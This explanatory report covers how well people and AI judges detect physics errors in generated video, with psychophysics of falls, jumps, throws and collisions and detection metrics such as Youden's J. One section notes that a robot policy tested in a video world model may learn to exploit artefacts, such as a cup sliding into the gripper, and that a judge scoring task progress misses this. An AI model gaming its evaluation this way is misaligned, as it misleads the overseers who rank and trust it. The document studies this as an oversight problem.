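# Can people or AI judges reliably notice physically impossible events in generated video?

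## What it means to notice a physical impossibility

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces video from a written description, a still image or a few earlier frames. Its clips can pass for camera footage and still show physically impossible events, such as a ball dropping too slowly, a hand going through a table, or a cup that never fills however long someone pours. Before engineers rely on such clips to train or test robots, a person or another model has to check whether the physics is right. How often these judges catch an error depends on what they are asked to decide, how large the error is, and how researchers count mistakes.

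### How a generator makes a clip

Most current generators work by diffusion, a method that Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, set out step by step. In training, a program takes a real clip, compresses it into a smaller array of numbers and mixes in random noise. A neural network receives the noisy version and estimates the noise. The training objective is the average squared gap between the noise that went in, $\epsilon$, and the network's estimate of it, $\epsilon_\theta$:

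$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the clip after $t$ steps of added noise. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, while the text or image steers each step. Mass, force and contact appear nowhere in the formula. The network lowers its error by reproducing what videos usually look like, so correct physics helps only as far as it shows up in the training clips. Those clips are a poor textbook. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, point out that internet video has plenty of common motions and cinematic edits and few clean physical interactions, and Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, suspect that slow-motion footage is one reason why generated objects fall too slowly.

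Video generators learn some physics even without being penalized for getting it wrong. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using the internal states of video diffusion models told plausible clips from implausible ones about 81% of the time. But the generated clips still contain physical errors, and Mei and colleagues conclude that neither better prompts nor larger models adequately fix this.

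### World models and their overseers

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, as *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. In the sense that matters for oversight, a video world model is a video generator used to predict or simulate what would happen in the physical world. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, the subject of *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), produce synthetic training data for robots and self-driving cars. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a robot simulator that Google DeepMind built on its Veo video generator. Its researchers run robot policies, the programs that turn what a robot's cameras see into movements, inside generated video, partly to find out whether a policy would do something unsafe before a real robot does it.

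In such a simulation, the gripper might close a centimetre to the left of a cup, and the generated cup might slide into its grip. The clip would show a success where a real robot would have missed. Mei and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which generators trained on too few failed attempts tend to move objects to where the robot can grasp them. A policy may learn to exploit such an artefact, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that the simulator may then rank it wrongly against other policies.

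The overseer is the person or model that must decide whether to rely on a clip. A judge is a multimodal model, one that takes in video frames as well as text, asked to rate or classify a clip's physical plausibility. Robot testing already includes automated scoring of generated video. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score clips from its simulator, but the model scores the robot's progress on its task, and a cup that slides into the gripper by itself looks like progress.

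### Three questions about one clip

Researchers have asked viewers versions of three different questions: whether a model generated a clip, whether it looks natural, and whether it breaks a physical law. The results are often presented together as if they measured the same skill. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had participants say whether each video was AI-generated. In *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024) asked how natural the speed of a jump looked. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a clip appeared physically realistic, which is a question about physical law phrased in terms of appearance.

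Public advice also conflates whether a clip shows impossible physics with whether AI generated it. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact-checkers' guide to fake footage, lists heavy objects that fall slowly alongside garbled lettering. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people debate whether media are real, includes "Physics & Motion" as a category of clues that commenters cite. Bad physics is a reasonable hint that a model made the clip, but the two questions can easily have different answers.

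A generated clip can obey physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the example of Google's Veo 3, which on the prompt "a basketball bouncing downstairs" can produce a ball that respects gravity, conserves momentum and deforms realistically on impact. (Whether the ball also falls at the right rate is something to measure, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues found Veo 3's falls too slow on average.)

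A real clip can look odd. The news site LatestLY covered a viral phone video of a man kicking a US federal vehicle. Some viewers thought it was AI-generated because the contact between his foot and the car looked "unnatural". The clip was genuine, and the glitches came from compression and the phone's high frame rate.

People tend to accept a ball that bounces as if gravity were about 60% of Earth's, according to *Escape from the Uncanny Valley* (2025), an article from NTT, the Japanese telecoms company whose laboratory ran the jumping study. In a video of an ordinary room on Earth, that bounce would break a physical law but could still look natural. Correct motion can also seem wrong in a miniature scene, because people expect objects at any scale to move as they would at human scale, according to *The Body Scaling Effect and Its Impact on Physics Plausibility* (2022).

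Zhang and colleagues add an example in which real footage shows a physically impossible event. When a video of melting ice is played backwards, every frame still comes from a camera, but the water refreezes in a warm room.

A viewer notices a physical impossibility when they correctly judge, from watching the video, that an event breaks physical law. A viewer who says "that's AI" may have spotted a waxy texture rather than a physical error, and "that looks fine" is an impression that may not match the physics.

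### Gross and graded violations

A physical violation is an event that no ordinary physical situation matching the scene could produce. Some violations are gross, meaning that the wrong kind of thing happens. For example, a traffic cone on the tarmac vanishes in a fake airport video that Thompson examined for Lead Stories (*Fact Check*, 2026). No playback speed or camera distance could make that possible. A viewer who misses it was probably looking elsewhere.

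Other violations are graded: the right kind of thing happens by the wrong amount. The standard example is a fall. If an object drops from rest through height $h$ in time $t$, its effective gravity, the downward acceleration one recovers from its motion, is

$$g_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2h}{t^2}$$

A ball falling on Earth should accelerate at 9.81 m/s², ignoring air resistance, and take 0.45 seconds to drop one metre. At 60% of Earth's gravity, the same drop takes 0.58 seconds. This is a large physical error, but it adds only 0.13 seconds, or about three frames at 24 frames per second, so a viewer can miss it even while looking directly at the ball.

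Graded violations, unlike gross ones, also depend on the rest of the scene. As Thozhiyoor and colleagues stress, a video has no built-in scale for distance or time, so a fall that looks slow might be a normal fall in slow motion, or the fall of a bigger ball further away. It counts as a violation only when the rest of the scene rules out both explanations, for instance because a recognisable basketball drops beside a person walking at normal speed. Many errors can be either gross or graded, such as a cup under a running tap that stays empty (gross) or fills 20% too slowly (graded).

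### Hits, false alarms and Youden's J

An overseer flags a clip when it reports a violation. The hit rate is the share of clips with a violation that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clips without a violation that it flags. Both matter, because an overseer could reach a perfect hit rate by flagging every clip. People do raise false alarms. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, they called a ball that obeyed Earth's gravity natural only 83.3% of the time.

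Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A value of 0 means that the overseer flags faulty and sound clips equally often, and so does not discriminate at all. A value of 1 means that it flags every faulty clip and no sound one. Zhang and colleagues write the same quantity the other way round, as the share of sound clips called realistic minus the share of faulty clips called realistic. With hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$,

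$$(1-F)-(1-H) = H-F = J$$

If an overseer flags 45 of 100 faulty clips and 10 of 100 sound ones, the hit rate is 0.45, the false-alarm rate is 0.10 and J is 0.35. That is well above chance, but 55 faulty clips still pass. They make up 38% of the 145 approved clips, so an engineer who trains a robot on the approved clips also trains it on physically impossible events.

J depends on how readily a viewer flags clips as well as how well they can tell faulty clips from sound ones. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions in psychology, treats each clip as producing some amount of felt oddness. Faulty clips produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so the viewer has to choose a level at which to start flagging, called the response criterion. Suppose both distributions are bell curves of equal width. If the overseer in the example lowers its criterion until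 it flags 30 of the sound clips, it will catch about 74 of the faulty ones. J rises to 0.44, although the overseer is no better at telling the clips apart. Instructions can raise or lower the criterion. Zhang and colleagues told viewers to label a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch, which should reduce both hits and false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a worse guide than J. In a set of 1,000 clips of which 100 are faulty, the overseer with a J of 0.35 judges 45 faulty and 810 fault-free clips correctly, for an accuracy of 85.5%. A judge that calls nearly everything realistic might miss 98 of the faulty clips and wrongly flag 9 of the fault-free ones. Its accuracy would be higher, at 89.3%, but its J would be only 0.01. This judge's accuracy is high because most of the clips are fault-free, and it would be low if most were faulty.

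### The curve behind a hit rate

With graded violations, the hit rate depends on the size of the error. This is usually shown as a curve, with error size, starting from zero, on the horizontal axis and the share of viewings in which people flag the clip on the vertical axis. The curve is normally shaped like a stretched S. It starts almost flat at the false-alarm rate, because people flag some clips that contain no error. It then climbs steeply over a middle range and flattens again near the top, usually a little short of 100%, because people blink and press wrong keys.

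The threshold is the size of distortion at which viewers call the clip unnatural half the time, where the curve crosses 50%. A sub-threshold error is smaller than the threshold of the overseer in question. Viewers can still notice such errors. They flag an error just below the threshold on nearly half of viewings, and miss one just above it almost as often. The threshold also depends on the viewer's criterion, since a viewer who hesitates to flag anything has a curve further to the right and so a higher threshold.

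A falling object in a generated video can move too slowly or too fast, and the motion that looks most natural need not be the correct one. NTT's *Discovery of Differences in the Brain's Perception of "Naturalness"* (2025) reports that a bouncing ball can look more natural under weak gravity than under Earth's. The gravity that looks most natural is then below 9.81 m/s², so a fall has to be much too slow before it looks as odd as one that is slightly too fast.

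A single hit rate averages over these differences. The 45 hits in the worked example could consist of 40 out of 50 vanishing objects and 5 out of 50 slow falls. The overseer would then flag slow falls at the same 10% rate as physically sound clips. It would have no ability to detect slow falls, but its overall J would still be a respectable 0.35. The same overseer would also get a different score on a test with a different mix of errors.

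To draw such a curve, researchers need to know the size of each error before anyone watches. They know the presence and size of a constructed violation because they put it into the clip on purpose. For example, in *The psychophysics of bouncing*, Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel (2023) set the gravity in an animation to a quarter or a sixteenth of Earth's. A labelled violation is one that human annotators reported, as in the expert annotations in *Physion-Eval*, so a collection of labelled violations omits any that the annotators missed.

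## How well people see errors in falling and thrown objects

Psychologists test how large an error in gravity people can see by animating a fall, a bounce or a jump, changing its acceleration by a known amount and asking viewers whether it looks natural. According to NTT, a ball bouncing at about 60% of Earth's gravity still looks natural to most people, but Yokosaka and colleagues found that human jumps look most natural close to Earth's gravity. NTT concludes that people judge balls with a rough model of gravity and human bodies with a precise one. That could be true, but the balls and the jumpers appeared in very different displays, and several of those differences affect what people notice.

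### Where the 60% figure comes from

NTT gives no source for the 60% figure, and wrote only "weaker gravity" in its press release on the same research. NTT was describing an experiment by Yokosaka and colleagues, who cite two papers from Michele Vicovaro's group at the University of Padova, but neither paper tested a ball bouncing at 60%.

In their bouncing study, Vicovaro and colleagues showed 30 students a black disc, 1 cm wide, that dropped 8.5 cm down a computer screen and rebounded. The students classified each animation as a physical bounce, the movement of a living thing, or neither. They chose "physical bounce" 26% of the time at Earth's gravity, 45% at a quarter of it and 52% at a sixteenth. These averages include rebounds that no real ball could make, so 26% is not the acceptance rate for a correct bounce. Still, the students did not classify any animation at Earth's gravity as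 a physical bounce on most viewings.

The short fall time may be part of the reason. The disc reaches the bottom in 0.13 seconds at Earth's gravity and in 0.53 seconds at a sixteenth of that, and Yokosaka and colleagues suggest that very short movements give viewers too little information to judge. Scale is probably another part, because nothing on the screen showed how big the disc was supposed to be. If a viewer took it for a tennis ball, about 7 cm across, the whole display would be at one-seventh scale, and the correct acceleration on the screen would be a seventh of 9.81 m/s², which lies between the two weaker settings. Some of the apparent preference for weak gravity could therefore come from viewers correctly judging how a bigger ball would fall.

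*Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues, 2021) does report a value of 60%, but for a light ball that fell without bouncing. Thirty students first handled two real spheres, both 5 cm across, one polystyrene (5 g) and one wooden (55 g). They then watched life-size copies fall down a wall from about two metres up, and pressed keys to speed up or slow down the fall until it looked natural. Some runs started at 0.1 times Earth's gravity and others at 2.5 times, so the two stopping points give the lowest and highest accelerations each student accepted.

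For polystyrene, the accepted range ran on average from 3.7 to 7.7 m/s², with a midpoint of 5.89 m/s², or 60% of Earth's gravity. For wood, it ran from 5.7 to 11.6 m/s², with a midpoint of 8.98 m/s², or 92%. The polystyrene result is the closest match to NTT's figure in the work that Yokosaka and colleagues cite. If NTT's figure comes from this result, the claim should be narrowed to say that people accept 60% of Earth's gravity for something they believe to be very light.

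### What the object seems to weigh

Air does slow a polystyrene ball more than a wooden one, but over this distance the wooden ball's average speed is only 7.6% higher. When the researchers added simulated air resistance to the animation, the students chose almost the same settings as before (5.69 m/s² for polystyrene and 8.63 m/s² for wood), even though the program was now slowing the light ball. They seem to have followed a rule of thumb that light things fall slowly, rather than a sense of how air affects a fall.

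In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion*, Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini asked 30 people to rate the naturalness of similar falls from 0 to 100, at accelerations between 0.5 and 2.1 times Earth's gravity. Ratings for the wooden sphere rose sharply between 0.5 and 0.9 and then hardly changed, so a wooden ball falling at twice the correct acceleration looked about as natural as one falling correctly. Ratings for polystyrene decreased as acceleration increased. Participants also rated steady acceleration only slightly higher than constant speed, 56 against 51 on average, even though nothing falls two metres from rest at a constant speed.

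A single threshold for all falling objects would therefore be misleading. If a video generator made everything fall at 60% of Earth's gravity, viewers would probably miss the error with the foam ball and be more likely to notice it with the wooden one.

### What there is to see in a one-metre drop

People may accept slow falls because they cannot see the difference. This is easy to check with the one-metre drop, which at 60% of Earth's gravity lasts about three frames too long at 24 frames per second. When a correctly falling ball hits the floor, the slow one is still 40 cm above it. The slow ball's average speed over the whole drop is about 23% lower.

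Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues took 6% as the smallest difference in speed that people can see, though only tentatively, because the figure comes from objects moving at constant speed. For a fall from a fixed height, a 6% difference in speed corresponds to about a 12% difference in gravity, which would add only 0.03 seconds to the one-metre drop, less than one frame. By that standard, people can easily tell the 60% fall from a correct one. Yet the students chose 60% on average for polystyrene, because they had the wrong expectation of how it falls, even though they could see the difference.

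Comparing two gravities is harder than comparing two speeds. In a 2018 experiment by Jörges and colleagues, which the Padova group reviews, people watched pairs of virtual tennis balls fly towards them and said which flight had the stronger gravity. They needed a difference of 13% to over 30% to answer accurately. A drop at 60% is still outside that range, but someone checking a single generated clip has to compare it with memory instead of a second flight.

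The height of the drop also matters, because the extra fall time grows with the square root of the height. At 60% of Earth's gravity, a 10 cm drop takes one extra frame and a 4 m drop takes about six. The same error in gravity therefore gives viewers much more evidence in a long drop than in a short one.

The direction of motion also biases how people see acceleration. In *A visual bias for falling objects*, Phan, Jörges and colleagues (2024) showed online participants a basketball crossing a simulated room 4 m wide and high, with people and a door in view for scale. The ball moved up, down, left or right, and participants said whether it was speeding up or slowing down. A ball moving down needed more acceleration than a ball moving up to appear to hold a constant speed, and left and right did not differ. The researchers found no reliable difference between the four directions in how finely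 people could distinguish accelerations.

Of the 182 people in one group and 158 in the other, only 59 and 58, respectively, gave usable curves for both the upward and downward directions. The accelerations also went no higher than 8 m/s², which is less than in a real fall.

This bias makes falls look less accelerated than they are. It explains less than it seems to about why people accept slow falls, because it affects both the clip and the real falls that a viewer remembers and compares it with. The bias should do more harm when a viewer reasons explicitly that a falling object ought to speed up and then looks for that change. Phan and colleagues also found that balls that crossed the room quickly got more "speeding up" answers, which suggests that people partly mistake speed for acceleration.

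### Jumps and the internal model of gravity

Yokosaka and colleagues started from recordings of real jumps and reduced each jumper to 41 white dots. They then multiplied the height of the jump by a factor $H$ and its duration by a factor $T$, each with nine values from about 0.5 to 2, which gave 81 versions. Thirty-two people rated how natural the speed of each one looked. Since distance under constant acceleration grows with the square of time, the edited jump has an effective gravity of

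$$g_{\text{eff}} = \frac{H}{T^2}\,g$$

and it obeys Earth's gravity whenever $T=\sqrt{H}$. A jump twice as high, for example, must last 1.41 times as long. Ratings were highest near this line, even for jumps much higher or lower than the original.

To explain the ratings, the researchers proposed that viewers carry an internal model of gravity, meaning an unspoken expectation of how gravity changes an object's speed. The viewer first takes in the speed $v_0$ at which the jumper leaves the ground. From this the viewer predicts the speed at each later moment under Earth's gravity, $v_{\text{pred}}(t)=v_0-gt$. The viewer then compares this prediction with the speed in the video, and the jump looks less natural as the typical gap grows:

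$$\text{error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(v(t_i)-v_{\text{pred}}(t_i)\bigr)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of moments compared.

Suppose a jump lasts half a second, and an editor doubles its height and halves its duration. The jumper then takes off four times as fast. Under Earth's gravity, a jump with that take-off speed should last 2 seconds, but this one lasts 0.25, which is 1.75 seconds too short. If the editor instead halves the height and doubles the duration, the take-off is a quarter as fast and the jump should last 0.125 seconds. It lasts 1 second, which is 0.875 seconds too long. The effective gravity is wrong by a factor of eight in both cases, but the error in duration is twice as large for the fast jump. Viewers did rate the fast jumps as less natural than the slow ones.

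Across the 81 versions, larger values of the model's error went with lower average ratings (a correlation of -0.89). The correlation was weaker when the researchers compared predicted heights (-0.58) or accelerations (-0.79) instead of speeds. They also tried the model with gravities from half to twice Earth's, and it fitted best close to the real value. If viewers had been applying the weak gravity that seemed to suit the bouncing disc, the model should have fitted best at a lower gravity.

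The high correlation is weaker evidence for the mechanism itself. A viewer who predicted only how long the jump should last would produce the same -0.89, because for these jumps the error in duration is proportional to the error in speed. A formula that measures how far a jump lies from the line $T=\sqrt{H}$, with no prediction by the viewer, gave -0.90. Yokosaka and colleagues suggest that a jump with the right total duration but the wrong changes in speed along the way could distinguish the proposed mechanism from predicting duration alone.

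Average ratings fell gradually, from about 0.65 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experiment did not measure a threshold. The claim that jumps look natural *only* near Earth's gravity is therefore also slightly overstated.

One possible reason people are stricter with a jumper than with a disc is that they have special mechanisms for perceiving bodies. Yokosaka and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard in which changes in gravity were easier to detect on a human character than on a ball. But viewers can also use a body to judge the scale of a scene. The dot figures stood 5 cm tall on the screen. If the jumper was about 1.7 m tall in life, a correct jump had an on-screen acceleration of roughly 0.29 m/s², less than half the weakest setting for the bouncing disc. It still looked natural, presumably because viewers know roughly how tall people are. Whether viewers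 could work out the scale may therefore explain the difference between the two experiments better than whether they were watching a body or a ball.

### A ball in a furnished room

A ball can look most natural under Earth's gravity when the scene shows how large things are. In *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, 16 people sat in front of a life-size virtual copy of a furnished laboratory with a human figure in it. A wooden ball 8 cm across rolled down a gentle ramp and dropped off the end. The participants tried to hit it with a hand-held cylinder, then said whether its motion was natural.

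At Earth's gravity, the median participant called the motion natural 83.3% of the time. The figure was 66.7% at half of Earth's gravity and 26.8% at double. When the ball rolled correctly but then fell at the wrong gravity, the figure was 58.3% for half gravity and 41.7% for double. The differences were statistically reliable.

Judged as overseers, though, people did poorly on slow falls. If those medians are treated as rates, "unnatural" answers have a false-alarm rate of about 17% and, at half gravity, a hit rate of about 33%, for a Youden's J of only 0.17. At double gravity, J is about 0.56. People also differed widely at half gravity, with an interquartile range of 74 percentage points, so some participants must have regularly rejected the slow ball while others nearly always accepted it.

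The participants' swings were more consistent than their judgements. On average they swung on time at Earth's gravity, 0.09 seconds too early when the ball rolled and fell at half gravity, and 0.05 seconds too late when it did so at double. Someone who timed every swing for a fall at 9.81 m/s², regardless of how the ball had moved on the ramp, would make these errors. Hiding the ball during the first part of its fall made no significant difference to the swings or the judgements. So the participants had a good working model of gravity, but they still called the half-gravity ball natural two times out of three.

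Trying to hit the ball may also have improved participants' judgements. They were more likely to call a motion natural when they had timed their swing well, even after the researchers controlled for the level of gravity. They could have taken a bad miss as a hint that something was wrong with the ball's fall. The researchers attribute the preference for Earth's gravity to both the scale cues from the furniture and the chance to act, but they did not test the task without the furniture or without the swing, so it is unclear how much each contributed. People checking clips on a monitor may have similar scale cues, but they cannot interact with the objects they see.

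### Real films at the wrong speed

Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019), in *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, tested which playback speeds people accept in ordinary footage. Ten observers adjusted the speed of excerpts, each about a second long, from 22 films to find the slowest and fastest speeds that still looked natural. For most of the films, they tolerated changes of up to a factor of two. The range was clearly narrower for scenes with human movement or falling objects, such as juggling, basketball and a somersault.

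Playing a film at a fraction $s$ of its proper speed multiplies every acceleration, including gravity, by $s^2$. Half speed therefore gives a quarter of Earth's gravity, and 77% speed gives about 60%. A slowdown to 77% would usually go unnoticed in a scene with nothing falling and nobody moving, but viewers are more likely to notice it when a person or a falling object is in view.

Two things limit how far this applies to generated video. The films were only about 3.4 degrees of visual angle across, which may have hidden detail. Also, changing the playback speed affects everything in the scene equally, whereas a generator can slow the ball and leave the people around it moving normally. That mismatch should make the error easier to notice, but only for viewers who compare the ball's motion with the people's.

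### Too slow, too fast, and who threw it

People are often more forgiving of motion that is too slow than of motion that is too fast. This was true for both the jumps and the virtual ball, and also in an earlier study of jumping, *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation* (Reitsma and Pollard, 2003). Reitsma and Pollard added errors to animated human jumps and found that people detected added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. People also detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed. This is possibly because a jumper's horizontal speed should stay almost constant in the air, so a change stands out, while the vertical speed is always changing.

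The direction of this bias depends on what set the object moving. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues animated a man throwing a tennis ball and changed only the speed at which the ball left his hand. The ball's flight still obeyed gravity, so the error was a mismatch between the throw and the flight. The program made the error larger until the viewer called the throw incorrect, then smaller until the viewer accepted it, and repeated this to estimate the threshold. A separate group saw a ball roll down a wooden ramp and fly off with the same release speeds and angles. Each group had 15 people. The table gives the average thresholds as changes in release speed.

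| What released the ball | Ball too slow | Ball too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Person, overarm | 25.8% | 47.9% |
| Person, underarm | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| Ramp matched to the overarm throw | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ramp matched to the underarm throw | 38.8% | 14.2% |

With a human thrower, viewers accepted balls that were much too fast but were stricter about slow ones. They accepted a 48% increase in release speed half the time, even though it more than doubles the length of the underarm throw. With the ramp, they were stricter about fast balls than slow ones, and this difference was largest in the version matched to the underarm throw.

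The researchers suspect that viewers of the human thrower did not compare the arm's movement with the ball's. Speeding up or slowing down the throwing movement to match the ball did not significantly change the thresholds. Viewers may instead have used their own experience of throwing to judge whether the ball travelled a plausible distance. They had little else to go on, since the decisive finger and wrist movements were hard to see. A very short underarm throw along that path is awkward to make, so it looks wrong. Viewers have no comparable experience to apply to a ball launched from a ramp.

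Averaged over all four conditions, viewers were no more sensitive with the human thrower than with the ramp. This seems to conflict with the 2008 finding that people spot gravity errors more easily on a human figure. Seeing a person may help viewers judge how that person's body moves through the air, but not how a ball the person has thrown moves.

People sometimes notice that a fall is too slow even when the object is dropped rather than thrown. The wooden sphere looked much less natural at half of Earth's gravity but still looked natural at double. In a 2002 experiment by Twardy and Bingham, which the Padova group also reviews, a bouncing ball looked less natural when gravity gradually weakened than when it gradually strengthened. Slow falls should therefore be somewhat easier for a checker to notice when an object looks heavy or bounces repeatedly. When a light object drops once in a scene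 with little to show its size, the error people are most likely to accept is a fall that is too slow. Measurements of effective gravity in generated clips show that falls do tend to be too slow.

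## How well people see errors in collisions

The error in a physically wrong collision occurs at one moment, unlike wrong gravity, which affects an entire fall. Viewers can compare the motion just before contact with the motion just after. Two objects can leave a collision in the wrong direction, at the wrong speed, too late or with the wrong spin. *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) measured how large such errors must be before people see them. The research came from computer graphics, where programmers simplify collision physics to keep games running smoothly and need to know which simplifications players will accept.

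### Two spheres in empty space

The basic animation showed two grey spheres, each 4 cm across, on a black screen with a white grid. One sphere was at rest. The other came in from the right at 6 or 12 cm per second and hit it off-centre. The researchers told viewers to imagine the spheres in outer space, with equal masses and no gravity or friction. If the spheres lose no energy, they must move apart at right angles, and the point of contact determines the direction each one takes.

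The program altered that outcome by a known amount. It turned the path of one or both spheres, changed the speed of both, inserted a pause at contact, or made the struck sphere set off before the other reached it, leaving a gap between them. Viewers pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the event looked natural or distorted. Fifteen people judged the angles, and 14 judged the speeds, pauses and gaps. In a final experiment, another 14 people watched a sphere hit a block or an object shaped like an L, a T or a plus sign, which then spun too fast or too slowly.

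The wrong directions and speeds were strictly impossible, because no pair of masses could have produced them. Each wrong spin, however, would have been correct for an object of some other density. The researchers told viewers to assume that the sphere and the object had the same density, and viewers complained more about the difficulty of this task than of any other. Viewers of an ordinary clip are not told how dense the objects are, so many odd-looking spins in generated video would not count as violations.

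### How a staircase finds a threshold

O'Sullivan and colleagues chose the size of each error with a staircase, the same kind of up-and-down procedure as in the throwing study, because showing every size equally often would waste many trials on errors that everyone or no one notices. To find the threshold for a pause, for example, the program lengthened the pause each time the viewer answered "natural" and shortened it each time the viewer answered "distorted". The researchers stopped after eight reversals, or changes of direction, and averaged the pause lengths at the last four. If those were 80, 50, 70 and 40 milliseconds, the estimated threshold would be 60 milliseconds.

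The procedure settles near the threshold because a pause that a viewer flags more than half the time will usually get shorter, and one flagged less than half the time will usually get longer. To stop viewers from predicting the next animation, the program ran up to 16 staircases at once and switched between them at random. Some started from a correct collision and others from a grossly distorted one. The starting point made no significant difference to the results, so viewers' answers were reasonably consistent.

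A staircase yields little data on false alarms, because few of its trials show a correct collision after it reaches the threshold. These experiments therefore don't provide enough data to calculate Youden's J.

### What viewers accepted

*Fool Me Twice* (Yeh, Reinman and colleagues, 2009) gives numbers for the thresholds that O'Sullivan and colleagues had mostly plotted on graphs. For speed, the thresholds are 40% too slow and 50% too fast. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so spheres that leave a collision 50% too fast carry 2.25 times the energy they should. The scene had no friction or gravity, so the extra energy had no source, yet viewers accepted the collision about half the time.

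Viewers tolerated speed-ups more than slow-downs, for both movement and spin. With falling objects, by contrast, people tend to accept slow motion more readily. The result is also surprising because everyday collisions lose energy. It may be that a slow departure looks like a weak hit, while a fast one still looks like a hit.

Yeh and colleagues list the tolerated error in direction as ranging from 50° one way to 60° the other. They do not say which sphere this applies to, but it is probably the striking sphere, because viewers were far more tolerant of errors in its path than in the struck sphere's. O'Sullivan and colleagues assume that viewers watch the struck sphere and treat the other as background, although they did not track eye movements. If they are right, a person checking a clip of a billiard shot could easily miss a cue ball that goes the wrong way after contact.

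Viewers were also more likely to accept a wrong direction if it sent the struck sphere further away from the line along which the other had arrived. In *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, Kaiser and Proffitt (1987) had found a preference for downward errors and attributed it to an expectation of gravity. But their moving disc always hit the other from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues had the sphere hit from below, viewers preferred upward errors, which rules out gravity as the explanation.

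Yeh and colleagues also list a spin range of -20 to +60 radians per second, but the units are probably wrong. At the speeds in the other experiments, a sphere could not make an object a few centimetres wide spin at 20 radians per second (about three turns per second), so there would not be that much spin to remove.

People were much stricter about timing and contact. On average, they accepted a 60-millisecond pause half the time. A one-metre fall at 60% of Earth's gravity takes about 130 milliseconds longer than it should and can still look natural, so a timing error is easier to see when it is concentrated at the moment of contact. All but one viewer tolerated a longer pause when the spheres moved slowly. O'Sullivan and colleagues did not find this effect reliable in their test, but a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 times.

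The listed threshold for a gap between two spheres is 1 mm, a fortieth of a sphere's width. Viewers accepted far larger gaps when the researchers turned the scene by almost 90°, so that one sphere hid the gap. Whether people notice that two objects never touched can therefore depend on the camera angle.

### Why an earlier experiment found stricter viewers

Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers were about twice as strict about angles as O'Sullivan and colleagues' viewers. They also tolerated only shorter pauses and did not accept any early departure of the struck object. O'Sullivan and colleagues followed the earlier procedure closely but replaced flat discs 1 cm across with shaded spheres 4 cm across and used a larger display. They suspect that the third dimension made viewers less certain about the paths. Because object size, display and apparent depth all changed together, it is unclear which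 of them mattered.

Familiarity with the setting seems to matter less. Kaiser and Proffitt showed collisions with friction, as on Earth, and without it, and found viewers competent in both settings. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, the only significant difference was that viewers accepted larger speed errors without friction.

The two experiments were very similar, yet their thresholds differed by a factor of two, which is a reason not to treat any of these thresholds as a constant of human vision. Generated clips usually show shaded, three-dimensional objects, so the more lenient thresholds are probably the better guide.

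### From a threshold to an acceptance rate

To estimate how often viewers would accept errors above or below the threshold, O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed that acceptance follows a bell curve with its peak at zero error:

$$p(x)=e^{-x^2/(2\delta^2)}$$

Here $x$ is the size of the error and $\delta$ sets the width of the curve. They chose $\delta$ so that $p$ equals one half at the threshold $T$, which requires $\delta = T/\sqrt{\ln 4}$. Substituting this into the curve gives a simpler form:

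$$p(x)=2^{-(x/T)^2}$$

With a threshold of 60 milliseconds, viewers would accept a one-frame pause at 24 frames per second (42 milliseconds) about 72% of the time ($2^{-0.48}$) and a two-frame pause about 26% of the time. They would accept a pause of 120 milliseconds, twice the threshold, about 6% of the time ($2^{-4}$). The hit rate is the remainder, so viewers would flag the one-frame pause on about 28% of viewings. Yeh and colleagues treat errors below the thresholds as imperceptible, which does not fit this curve.

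The curve can have a different width on each side. With thresholds of 40% for slow-downs and 50% for speed-ups, viewers would accept a 40% slow-down half the time and a 40% speed-up about 64% of the time.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because the experiments determine only one point on each side of the curve and the rest comes from its assumed shape. The formula also implies that viewers always accept a correct collision, so it doesn't account for false alarms.

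Averaging the curve's acceptance rates over a whole clip can mask one bad bounce, as O'Sullivan and colleagues illustrate with two animations of bouncing balls. Their program nudged the balls towards chosen spots on the floor, which distorted the direction of each bounce. The average acceptance rate for direction was nearly the same in both animations, at 89% and 88%, but the worst bounce had a rate of 2% in the first and 35% in the second. A viewer would probably reject the first animation because of its worst bounce, so the lowest rate is more informative than the average.

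### What hides a bad collision

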